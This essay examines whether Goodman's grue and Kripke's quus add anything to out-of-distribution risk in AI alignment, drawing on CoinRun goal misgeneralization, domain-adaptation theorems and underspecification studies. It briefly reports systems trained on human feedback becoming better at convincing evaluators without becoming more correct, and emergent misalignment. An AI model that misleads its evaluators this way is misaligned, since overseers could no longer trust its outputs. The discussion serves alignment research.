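# Does philosophical underdetermination add anything to out-of-distribution risk in AI alignment?

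## The question and the basic terms

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on the goals their designers intend. Much of its evidence is behavioural. Researchers observe what a system does in some situations and infer what it will do in others. But any record of behaviour is consistent with more than one goal. Many machine learning researchers treat this as the familiar statistical problem of testing a system in one setting and using it in another. Some philosophers think twentieth-century puzzles about induction and meaning show that no further evidence could settle which goal a system has. A small video game is enough to introduce the terms of this disagreement.

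### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a platform game built to study how learning systems generalize. In the original version, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels, so a learner cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them.

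In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on video-game levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level. The network learned to play well. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places and tested the network without further training. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

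In the training levels, the coin was at the end, so an agent aiming to "get the coin" earned the same reward as one aiming to "go to the end". The reward therefore could not favour either aim. When the coin was moved, the two aims required different behaviour.

The scores still need careful interpretation, because a player that ignores coins will often bump into one. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may come entirely from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

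"Go to the end" is ambiguous too. It could mean "keep moving right" or "get to the wall". Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by building levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The network also had a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation and so guides the training of the part that picks the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions just beside the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The same training had therefore produced two components that fit different goals, neither of which was the intended one.

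The agent went for the coin far more often when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *CoinRun* also describes an agent, ACE, that kept learning in the changed levels without receiving any reward information there. ACE turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. Its rewards had been just as ambiguous, and the difference came from the extra unrewarded experience and the method's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit its training data equally well.

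### Training, distributions and goals

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that some score improves. In CoinRun, the input is the picture on the screen, the output is a move and the score is the reward. A distribution specifies how likely each possible input is. The CoinRun training distribution gave zero probability to levels with the coin anywhere other than the right-hand end.

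A test set is a collection of examples that researchers hold back from training. Ordinarily it comes from the same distribution as the training examples, and a good result on it shows that the network has done more than memorize. In the usual notation, a learner looks for a rule $h$ that keeps the average loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)]$$

small, where $D$ is the distribution of inputs $x$ and $\ell$ measures how badly $h$ does on each. The classical guarantees of learning theory link results on a sample to the average under that same $D$ and that same $\ell$. As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, point out, this does not establish that a small average loss achieves what the designers wanted. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or correct answers in a system's training and those it meets in use. Out-of-distribution (OOD) risk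 is the chance that a system that does well on its training distribution does badly after such a shift.

"Goal" has at least two senses in this literature. Langosco and colleagues use a behavioural sense, in which an agent's "behavioral objective" is the reward function it appears to optimize, whatever goes on inside it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a more demanding sense, in which a system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A network that had only acquired a reflex for pressing "right" could have a goal in the first sense but not the second.

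Goal attribution is the claim that a system is pursuing one particular goal. "It is trying to reach the right-hand side" attributes a goal, whereas "it will run past the coin" only predicts what the system will do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate the difference with a dog that whines at the door and then plays once it is outside. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Watching how it behaves with an openly sceptical owner would help to tell which. For today's language models, Smith and colleagues think that such claims about beliefs and goals are difficult at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst. Underdetermination means that the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses.

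### Goal misgeneralization

The failure in CoinRun is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues say it occurs when an agent trained on a reward $R$ earns little of that reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward $R'$. If the agent no longer acts capably after the change, the failure is one of capability instead.

To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations and moves in a run. One explanation treats the system as an agent with some reward function, the other as a mere device following some fixed policy:

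$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Here $\eta_{\text{agt}}$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}$ are priors over how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone looks at the behaviour. Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization if, on average over the test trajectories, reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}>p_{\text{dev}}$. The method worked as intended in a toy grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a run to the goal's old location came from an agent, and about 0.07 for a run in which a memorized path had broken down. The goal is then inferred with Bayes' rule, $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, so the answer depends partly on the researcher's prior. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior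 over goals is generally hard to define.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines goal misgeneralization as a system learning an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to unwanted outputs in new situations. Underdetermination is therefore already part of the technical definition. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is faultless, as *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) emphasizes. Rewarding the wrong thing is a separate problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. The report cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers correct more often.

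Calling a behavior a mistake also requires a reference to what somebody intended. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about lines or about yellow things, and the training rewards did not distinguish between the two.

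### Three levels of evidence

Whether evidence can settle a system's goal depends on how much of it one imagines having. Three levels matter here:

- *Finite behaviour* is the outputs observed so far, on a limited set of inputs. Every real evaluation yields evidence of this kind, including an evaluation on deliberately strange inputs.
- *Complete behaviour* is the system's output on every possible input, with its weights held fixed. This is an idealization. A CoinRun screen has a finite number of pixels and colours, so the list of possible screens is finite, but nobody could ever run through it.
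- *The full record* is complete behaviour together with the weights, the internal activity and the training history.

Training history belongs in the full record because some philosophers think it helps determine what a system's outputs are about. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) proposes that the outputs of a credit-scoring network called SmartCredit express the property of being high risk because training scored the network against cases that people had labelled as high risk. On such an account, two networks with identical weights could have outputs with different meanings if people had trained them against different labels.

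The middle level provides a test for every argument in the dispute. If the inputs now follow a new distribution $D'$ and a new loss $\ell'$ measures success, the system's average loss is $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}[\ell'(h,x)]$. Someone who knows what $h$ does on every $x$ may still be unsure which situations will arise or which answers would be right in them, but that uncertainty is about the world and what people want, not about how the system will behave. So if something about the system's goal remains undetermined once its complete behaviour is known, it cannot be OOD risk, because no untested input is left.

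For this test, "input" must include everything that reaches the system, such as the earlier part of a conversation or the date. Further training changes the weights and so produces a new system with its own complete behaviour.

Knowing the CoinRun agent's complete behaviour would tell us what it does wherever the coin is and whatever the walls are like. It might not tell us whether the agent is trying to reach the right-hand side, or trying to reach the coin with a false belief about where coins are that nothing can correct, because both explanations can predict the same move on every screen. The test leaves open whether the difference between them is real or matters.

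### The statistical view and the in-principle view

The philosophical side of the dispute draws on two famous examples. Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green before a specified time and blue thereafter, so every green thing seen before that time fits "grue" as well as "green". Saul Kripke invented "quus", or quaddition, a rule that gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added larger numbers, all their past answers fit both rules.

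The *statistical view* is that arguments from grue and quus add nothing to OOD risk. On this view, they only restate, more strikingly, the lesson of the CoinRun experiment that a system's record on some inputs doesn't settle how it will behave on others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are the clearest recent representatives of the outlook behind this view, since their central proposal is to "reduce alignment to generalization". They replace the single training objective with a family of requirements, each a triple $(\ell, D, \tau)$ of a loss, a distribution and a threshold for acceptable loss (here $\tau$ is not the trajectory of the earlier formulas). A system does well if it has a low probability of violating a requirement drawn at random from the family, including requirements it did not encounter in training. One requirement could be to collect the coin wherever it lies. Shalev-Shwartz and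 Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people intend, and when success will carry over to unseen requirements. Their proposal is about alignment in general, and the statistical view adds the claim that Goodman and Kripke have nothing more to contribute once the problem is put in these terms.

Work on language models often takes a similar view. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) treats alignment as a generalization problem and lists recent surprises. One is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely.

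The *in-principle view* is that grue and quus show that further evidence cannot settle which goals an AI system has. The philosopher Marcus Arvan defends this view in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), arguing that nobody can know whether a language model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves. "Cannot settle" can mean three different things.

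Underdetermination may mean that no *finite* behaviour settles the goal. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, with the training data in place of a person's past sums. On their account, success on a finite set of OOD tests does not by itself show that a model has acquired the rule, because the tests only add more cases to a finite list. Finite data can still narrow the possibilities, however. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses data about an AI system's behaviour to derive bounds on its beliefs, and finds that, given assumptions about the system's competence, such data limit its future behaviour to a range but do not determine it exactly.

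A stronger claim is that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not settle its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved such a result with humans in mind. They assume an observer who already knows a person's policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every state, and wants to split it into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and bias. For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, and watching the person in more environments does not help. The theorem depends on making no assumptions about the planner. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model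 Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify the goal of an agent that optimizes perfectly, given further strong assumptions that language-model agents are unlikely to meet. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring people's preferences requires assumptions that observation cannot supply, not that people have no preferences.

The most radical claim, made by the sceptic in Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, is that there is *no fact* for evidence to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows the speaker faultless access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour that could bear on what they meant. If the speaker still cannot cite anything that makes it true that they meant addition rather than quaddition, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. Kripke called the further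 conclusion, that the whole idea of meaning vanishes, "insane and intolerable". He offered, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a way to keep talking of meaning while conceding that the facts the sceptic asks for are missing. Applied to AI, the no-fact claim implies that even the full record would not settle a system's goal.

If there is no fact about which goal a system has, no record of its behaviour can reveal one. The reverse does not follow, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves room for a fact about goals that lies in an agent's inner workings and might be found there. Complete behaviour could answer only one of the three claims, the one about finite behaviour, at least so far as the doubt concerns what the system will do. Anyone who argues from finite behaviour alone and wants to add something to OOD risk therefore has to say what is in doubt besides the system's response to untried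 inputs.

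## What ordinary out-of-distribution risk is

On the statistical view, doubt about a system's goal is doubt about how it will behave on untested inputs. The doubt that remains after a test depends on where the test inputs come from. If they come from the same distribution as the inputs the system later receives, even a test with no failures supports a definite guarantee.

### What a clean test guarantees

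Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and testers draw $n$ inputs independently. The chance that they see no failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p=3/n$. After $n$ clean trials they can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. A hundred operations without a complication are compatible with a true risk as high as 3%, and 3,000 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.1%.

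The calculation requires no knowledge of how the system works, but it holds only if the inputs in use come from the tested distribution. For example, a system might fail on every input of one rare kind and on nothing else. If that kind makes up one input in 100,000 during testing, 3,000 trials will produce no failures 97% of the time, and the testers will correctly conclude that the failure rate on their test distribution is below 0.1%. If the rare kind then makes up one input in ten during use, the system will fail 10% of the time, a hundred times that limit. If the rare kind never occurs in testing, as levels with a moved coin never occurred in the original CoinRun training, running more trials from the same distribution will not reveal the failure.

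### Changed inputs and changed answers

Inputs and correct answers can change separately. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that is trained on some users' email and then used for a new user. The new user may receive a different mix of email but agree with the others about what is spam. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct answer to each input stays the same. Or the new user may receive the same mix but regard newsletters, which the others welcomed, as spam. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) calls this kind of change posterior drift.

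Someone who knew how the filter classifies every possible email could work out its error rate for any new mix of email, but would still have to ask the new user whether they classify the same emails differently from earlier users (posterior drift).

When only the inputs change, it is sometimes possible to guarantee a limit on the error in use. For each input that occurs in use, divide its probability in training by its probability in use, and let $C$ be the smallest of these ratios. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) explains that the error in use is then at most $1/C$ times the error on the training distribution. If the rare kind in the example above is a single input, $C$ is 1/10,000. The true error on the test distribution was 0.001%, and 10,000 times that is 10%, exactly the system's error in use. But the testers knew only that the error was below 0.1%, and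 multiplying that by 10,000 gives a useless limit of 1,000%. To guarantee a failure rate below 0.1% in use, they would have needed about 30 million trials without a failure, and they would have had to know $C$. If some input in use has no chance of appearing in training, $C$ is zero and there is no guarantee.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David and colleagues derived a more general bound that works even when the training inputs and the new inputs do not overlap, and when some correct answers change. It covers yes-or-no questions. The training setting is the source, $S$, and the setting of use is the target, $T$. The learner picks a rule $h$ from some class of rules $H$, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the fractions of source and target inputs that $h$ gets wrong. Then

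$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')].$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is what an ordinary test measures. Say the spam filter misjudges 3% of the old users' email.

The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that affect the outputs of the rules in $H$. Any two rules in $H$ disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of rules. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 2% of the old email and 12% of the new, half the divergence is 10 percentage points. A change that doesn't affect any rule's output, such as a new font, adds nothing to the divergence.

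The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the single rule that does best on source and target together. If that rule misclassifies 1% of the old email and 2% of the new, $\lambda$ is 3%.

The filter's error on the new email is then at most 3 + 10 + 3 = 16%. The proof compares the filter with the best joint rule. Wherever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 3 + 1 = 4% of the old email. They therefore disagree on at most 4 + 10 = 14% of the new email. The joint rule is wrong on 2% of the new email, so the filter is wrong on at most 14 + 2 = 16%.

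Researchers can estimate the divergence without knowing any correct answers, by mixing old and new emails and training a classifier to tell which are which. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. An estimate from samples needs a correction that grows with the VC dimension of $H$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in $H$ can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of only 10, with 10,000 unlabelled emails from each side and 95% confidence, the correction adds 57 percentage points to the bound. With a million emails from each side, it adds about 7. Large neural networks have far greater VC dimensions, so for them the bound is more useful for showing what success after a shift depends on than for producing numbers.

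The term $\lambda$ cannot be estimated without labelled target data, because it includes an error rate on the target, and measuring that rate requires correct answers for target inputs. To handle this, Ben-David and colleagues assume that some rule in the class does well in both settings.

Ignoring $\lambda$ can lead to very large errors on the target. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) discusses methods that re-encode the inputs so that source and target look alike, often on the grounds that this reduces two of the bound's three terms. But *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which many such methods minimize their training objective while the target error is arbitrarily bad. To see how, suppose that half of each mailbox is spam and that the encoding matches old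 spam with new legitimate email, and old legitimate email with new spam. The two mailboxes then look identical, and a filter that is perfect on the old one is wrong about every new email.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the problem

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a better algorithm would not remove the need for such assumptions. In a whole-number version of their central example, the points run from 0 to 999. The source contains only the odd points, and the correct answer for each of them is 0. The target contains only the even points. The class $H$ consists of threshold rules, which answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 from there on.

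Any interval of the line contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even points, so half the divergence is only 0.002. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point occurs in both settings, so no point's answer can change between them. Suppose the correct answer for every even point is 1. A rule that answers 0 everywhere then fits the training data perfectly and gets every target point wrong. This failure shows up only in $\lambda$, which is 0.998 because no single threshold does well on both sets.

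The correct answer for every even point could also have been 0, and the learner would still have received the same labelled odd points and unlabelled even points. Any rule it produces is wrong under one set of answers exactly where it is right under the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. So for every algorithm, however much source data and unlabelled target data it receives, there is a set of correct answers that makes it err on at least half of the target inputs with a probability of at least one half. Like addition and quaddition, the two sets of answers agree on every labelled case but differ elsewhere.

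Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also proved that a low $\lambda$ is not enough if the divergence is large. A low $\lambda$ and a small divergence are enough together, even without the covariate shift assumption, which cannot replace either of them.

Another remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The best threshold rule switches from 1 to 0 at 0.7 and errs on 10% of the inputs. In use, all the inputs fall between 0.9 and 1. The learner has the same data whether the correct answer there is still 1 or is now 0. In the first case, the original rule is always wrong and reweighting corrects every error. In the second, the original rule is always right and reweighting makes it always wrong.

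### Equal test scores, different behaviour

These theorems are about worst cases. Whether ordinary training leads to similar problems is an empirical question, and two older sets of experiments are still the standard evidence.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies learned from the same data and differed only in the starting weights of a final layer and the order of the training examples. On new examples from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

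The researchers then gave all 100 models HANS, a test that uses sentence pairs to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. By that rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

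Every model still scored at least 93% on the word-overlap pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, so the better models were not just more reluctant to find an implication. But none of the 100 scored above 4% on passives, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor". Random details of training determined how a model handled some constructions, while the shared data and architecture led all the models to the same mistake on others.

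The differences also showed up in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later research grouped the 100 models in two ways, by their scores on the word-overlap part of HANS and by their position in the "loss landscape", where each setting of the weights is a location and its loss on the training task is the height. The two groupings almost coincided, with models that had picked up some syntax in one basin and models that treated a sentence as a bag of words in another. So the weights held information about generalization that the ordinary test score did not.

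In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern well beyond language. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To detect this, they retrained a model several times with small arbitrary changes, checked that the scores on held-out data matched, and ran "stress tests" on inputs chosen to expose differences between the models.

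In one study they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier trained on far more images, changing the seed only for the final stage of training. The stress tests used corrupted versions of the ordinary test images. The table gives the average accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

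| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |

A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. The larger model was much more accurate on the corrupted images on average, but its copies still differed arbitrarily from one another, and on images with altered contrast they differed more than the smaller model's copies did.

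The effect appeared in medical systems too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies differed more in performance on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The test with the unfamiliar camera used only 287 images, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample did not explain the larger variation.

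D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the wrong rule scores best on the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement, so the best possible score on the training distribution required using it, and every retrained copy would probably have the same flaw. In an underspecified procedure, a good rule can score as well as a bad one, and accidents of training determine which is learned. Both kinds of failure are OOD risk, but they call for different remedies. If the procedure is underspecified, extra requirements can select the good rule without lowering accuracy on the original test, whereas a classifier that ignores the ink will score worse on that test.

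A simulated epidemic in the same paper shows what kind of evidence can help. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/L$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $L$ is the average length of an infection. Early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with five-day infections gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with ten-day infections. But in the standard model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 23% with five-day infections and about 40% with ten-day infections. Clinical data on how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two cases, while more early case counts would not.

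BERT and ResNet-50 are tiny by today's standards, so we can infer little about current systems from their exact scores. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that the problem remains, because two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently. The paper concludes that standard evaluations cannot provide enough assurance about widely used general-purpose systems. It is a position paper based on earlier results and reports no new experiments on current models. Emergent misalignment in recent language models does at least confirm that generalization can still surprise researchers.

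Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a theoretical reason to worry that training might miss the intended rule even when that rule fits the data better than a simpler one. In Bayesian models of learning, a simple solution can be preferred to a complex one that fits slightly better, as long as the data are limited. They acknowledge that ordinary training does not necessarily find the solutions that Bayesian theory predicts.

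In all these experiments, researchers found the differences in behaviour by trying more inputs. A complete record of each model's behaviour would have included all of these differences.

### The assumptions behind any guarantee

The most direct way to address OOD risk is to collect labelled examples from the new setting. Once testers can sample inputs from the distribution the system will face, and can recognize a failure, the $3/n$ rule applies again. It applies only to that distribution, so another shift raises the same problem.

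Without labelled examples from the new setting, every guarantee depends on an assumption that the available data often cannot confirm. One such assumption is covariate shift, which holds that the distribution of inputs may change but each input's correct answer stays the same. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when the possible inputs vastly outnumber those sampled, the same input will hardly ever appear in both the training sample and the new one. Any pattern of answers in the two samples is then consistent with the assumption.

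Even if the assumption holds, it may not be enough. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied a very favourable case. The correct answers stay the same, every input is at least half as likely in training as in use, and the learner knows a very simple class of rules that contains one that makes no errors in use. In the worst case, the number of examples it needs still grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of only 100 pixels, a learner would need at least 870 trillion examples to reach an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence.

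Learning after a shift often works in practice, so real tasks must have some helpful structure that these worst cases lack. Ben-David describes one candidate, that the boundaries between different answers mostly run through regions where few inputs fall. If that is true, and if the correct answers stay the same and the training data covers the target inputs well enough, a learner can succeed just by copying the answer of the nearest training example. But which example is nearest depends on how one measures similarity, and the assumption may hold on one measure and fail on another. Ben-David lists which assumptions make sense in practice as an open problem. Goodman's puzzle about "grue" concerns the same choice, since the puzzle is what entitles anyone to extend one regularity to new cases rather than another that fits the evidence equally well.

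## Goodman's grue: which regularities may be projected

In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman (1955) argued that instances support extending some generalizations to new cases but not others. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to expect other pieces to conduct it, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to expect the other men there to be third sons. Goodman called generalizations of the first kind "lawlike" or "projectible" and asked what distinguishes them from the rest.

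Goodman thought nobody could prove that the future will resemble the past. He instead wanted rules that separate good predictions from bad ones, much as logic separates valid deductions from invalid ones. The grue argument shows that one promising set of rules fails to do this.

### The argument step by step

The rules came from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Roughly, they held that evidence confirms a hypothesis if what the hypothesis claims about everything is true of the things observed so far. Goodman's argument against them has five steps:

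1. Before some time $t$, people examine many emeralds, and all of them are green.
2. An object is *grue* if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue.
3. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green, so each one is an instance of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".
4. If instances confirm a hypothesis, the two hypotheses are equally well confirmed.
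5. But the first implies that emeralds examined after $t$ will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

No emerald changes colour in this story. If all emeralds are grue, the ones that nobody examines until after $t$ were blue all along.

The problem extends beyond emeralds. Goodman also defined an "emerose" as an emerald examined before $t$ or a rose examined later. Every emerose examined so far is grue, which would confirm the prediction that roses examined later will be blue. With suitably defined words, the same green emeralds would confirm any prediction about anything.

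Goodman thought it obvious that the evidence supports the hypothesis that later emeralds will be green, not blue. He concluded that step 4 must be restricted to projectible hypotheses, but it is difficult to say which hypotheses are projectible.

An obvious reply is that "grue" is a trick word, because its definition mentions a time. In this spirit, the logician Rudolf Carnap proposed that "purely qualitative" properties are the projectible ones. Goodman answered by defining a companion word. An object is *bleen* if someone examines it before $t$ and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define ours like this:

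- *green* means grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen;
- *blue* means bleen if examined before $t$, and otherwise grue.

For people whose basic color words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word with a time in its definition. Banning every hypothesis that someone could restate by mentioning a particular place or time would exclude all hypotheses. Even "All grass is green" is equivalent to "All grass in London or elsewhere is green".

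Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points out that only part of Goodman's problem was new. David Hume knew in the eighteenth century that a past pattern can continue in more than one way. Goodman added the symmetry between the two vocabularies. Each can be defined from the other using the same sentences with the words exchanged, so any formal feature that seems to favour "green" has a counterpart that favours "grue". If grue adds anything to the statistical account of OOD risk, it must come from this symmetry.

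### Grue as a choice of rules

In learning-theory terms, each input is an emerald and the date when someone first examines it, and the correct answer is the emerald's colour. The source contains the emeralds examined before $t$, and the target contains the others. "All green" and "all grue" both make no errors on the source but give different answers for every target input.

If the emeralds are in fact grue, the correct answer changes from green to blue at $t$. This counts as posterior drift if the input leaves out the date, because the same kind of emerald then has a different correct answer after $t$. If the input includes the date, the same event counts as covariate shift, because no input from before $t$ recurs and each dated emerald keeps its one answer.

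Whether a learner predicts green or blue depends on the rules it can choose from. The table shows what happens to the two terms that the Ben-David bound adds to the source error. "All blue" and "all bleen" give the opposite answers to "all green" and "all grue", respectively.

| Rules available | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ if later emeralds are green | $\lambda$ if later emeralds are blue |
|---|---|---|---|
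| All green, all blue | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All grue, all bleen | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In every row, the learner can fit the source perfectly, so its error on the target is at most the sum of the two terms. With the first pair of rules, the bound guarantees perfect predictions if later emeralds are green and guarantees nothing if they are blue. With the second pair, the reverse holds. With all four rules, one is sure to be right, so $\lambda$ is zero. But the rules now include both "all green" and "all grue", which agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target. The divergence therefore rises to its maximum, and the learner cannot tell which of the two to use.

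Leaving "all grue" out of the class therefore gives a useful guarantee only if the emeralds stay green, and nothing observed before $t$ shows whether they will. Swoyer (2003), in *Supplement to Relativism*, illustrates the general problem with curves. Many different curves pass through any set of plotted points, so a learner has to restrict the hypotheses it considers. One way is to consider only hypotheses that use projectible concepts, which leaves Goodman's question of which concepts are projectible.

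### Whether "shift" depends on the vocabulary

Someone who thinks grue adds to OOD theory could make a more ambitious claim. The theory is about what happens when a distribution changes, but perhaps whether it has changed depends on the words used to describe it. Suppose first that all emeralds are green, and then that all emeralds are grue:

| What is true | Vocabulary | Before $t$ | After $t$ | Apparent change |
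|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | green/blue | green | green | none |
| | grue/bleen | grue | bleen | complete |
| All emeralds are grue | green/blue | green | blue | complete |
| | grue/bleen | grue | grue | none |

Speakers of the two languages seem to disagree about when a shift has happened. To see whether they really do, we need a measure of change. A standard one is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

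$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of emeralds examined before $t$ and $Q$ the distribution of those examined later. If each record includes the date, translation between the two vocabularies is invertible. For example, "examined after $t$ and green" describes exactly the same emeralds as "examined after $t$ and bleen". Every event in one vocabulary matches an event in the other with the same probabilities, so the total variation between $P$ and $Q$ is the same in both. It is 1, the maximum, in all four rows because the event "examined before $t$" has probability 1 under $P$ and 0 under $Q$.

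This measure treats the two languages alike, but it is not much use, because by this measure any later set of emeralds differs completely from any earlier set. A more informative comparison has to ignore the date. The total variation is then 0 in the rows with no apparent change and 1 in the others. In a less extreme case, 90% of emeralds are green before $t$ and 60% are green afterwards, and the rest are blue. Without the dates, the change is 0.3 in terms of green and blue. In terms of grue, it is 0.5, because 90% of emeralds are grue before $t$ and 40% are grue afterwards.

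The vocabularies give different results because removing the date merges different cases in each. An English speaker who removes it treats early green emeralds as the same as late green ones. A speaker of the other language treats them as the same as late blue ones, since both are grue. Each speaker assumes something about which differences matter.

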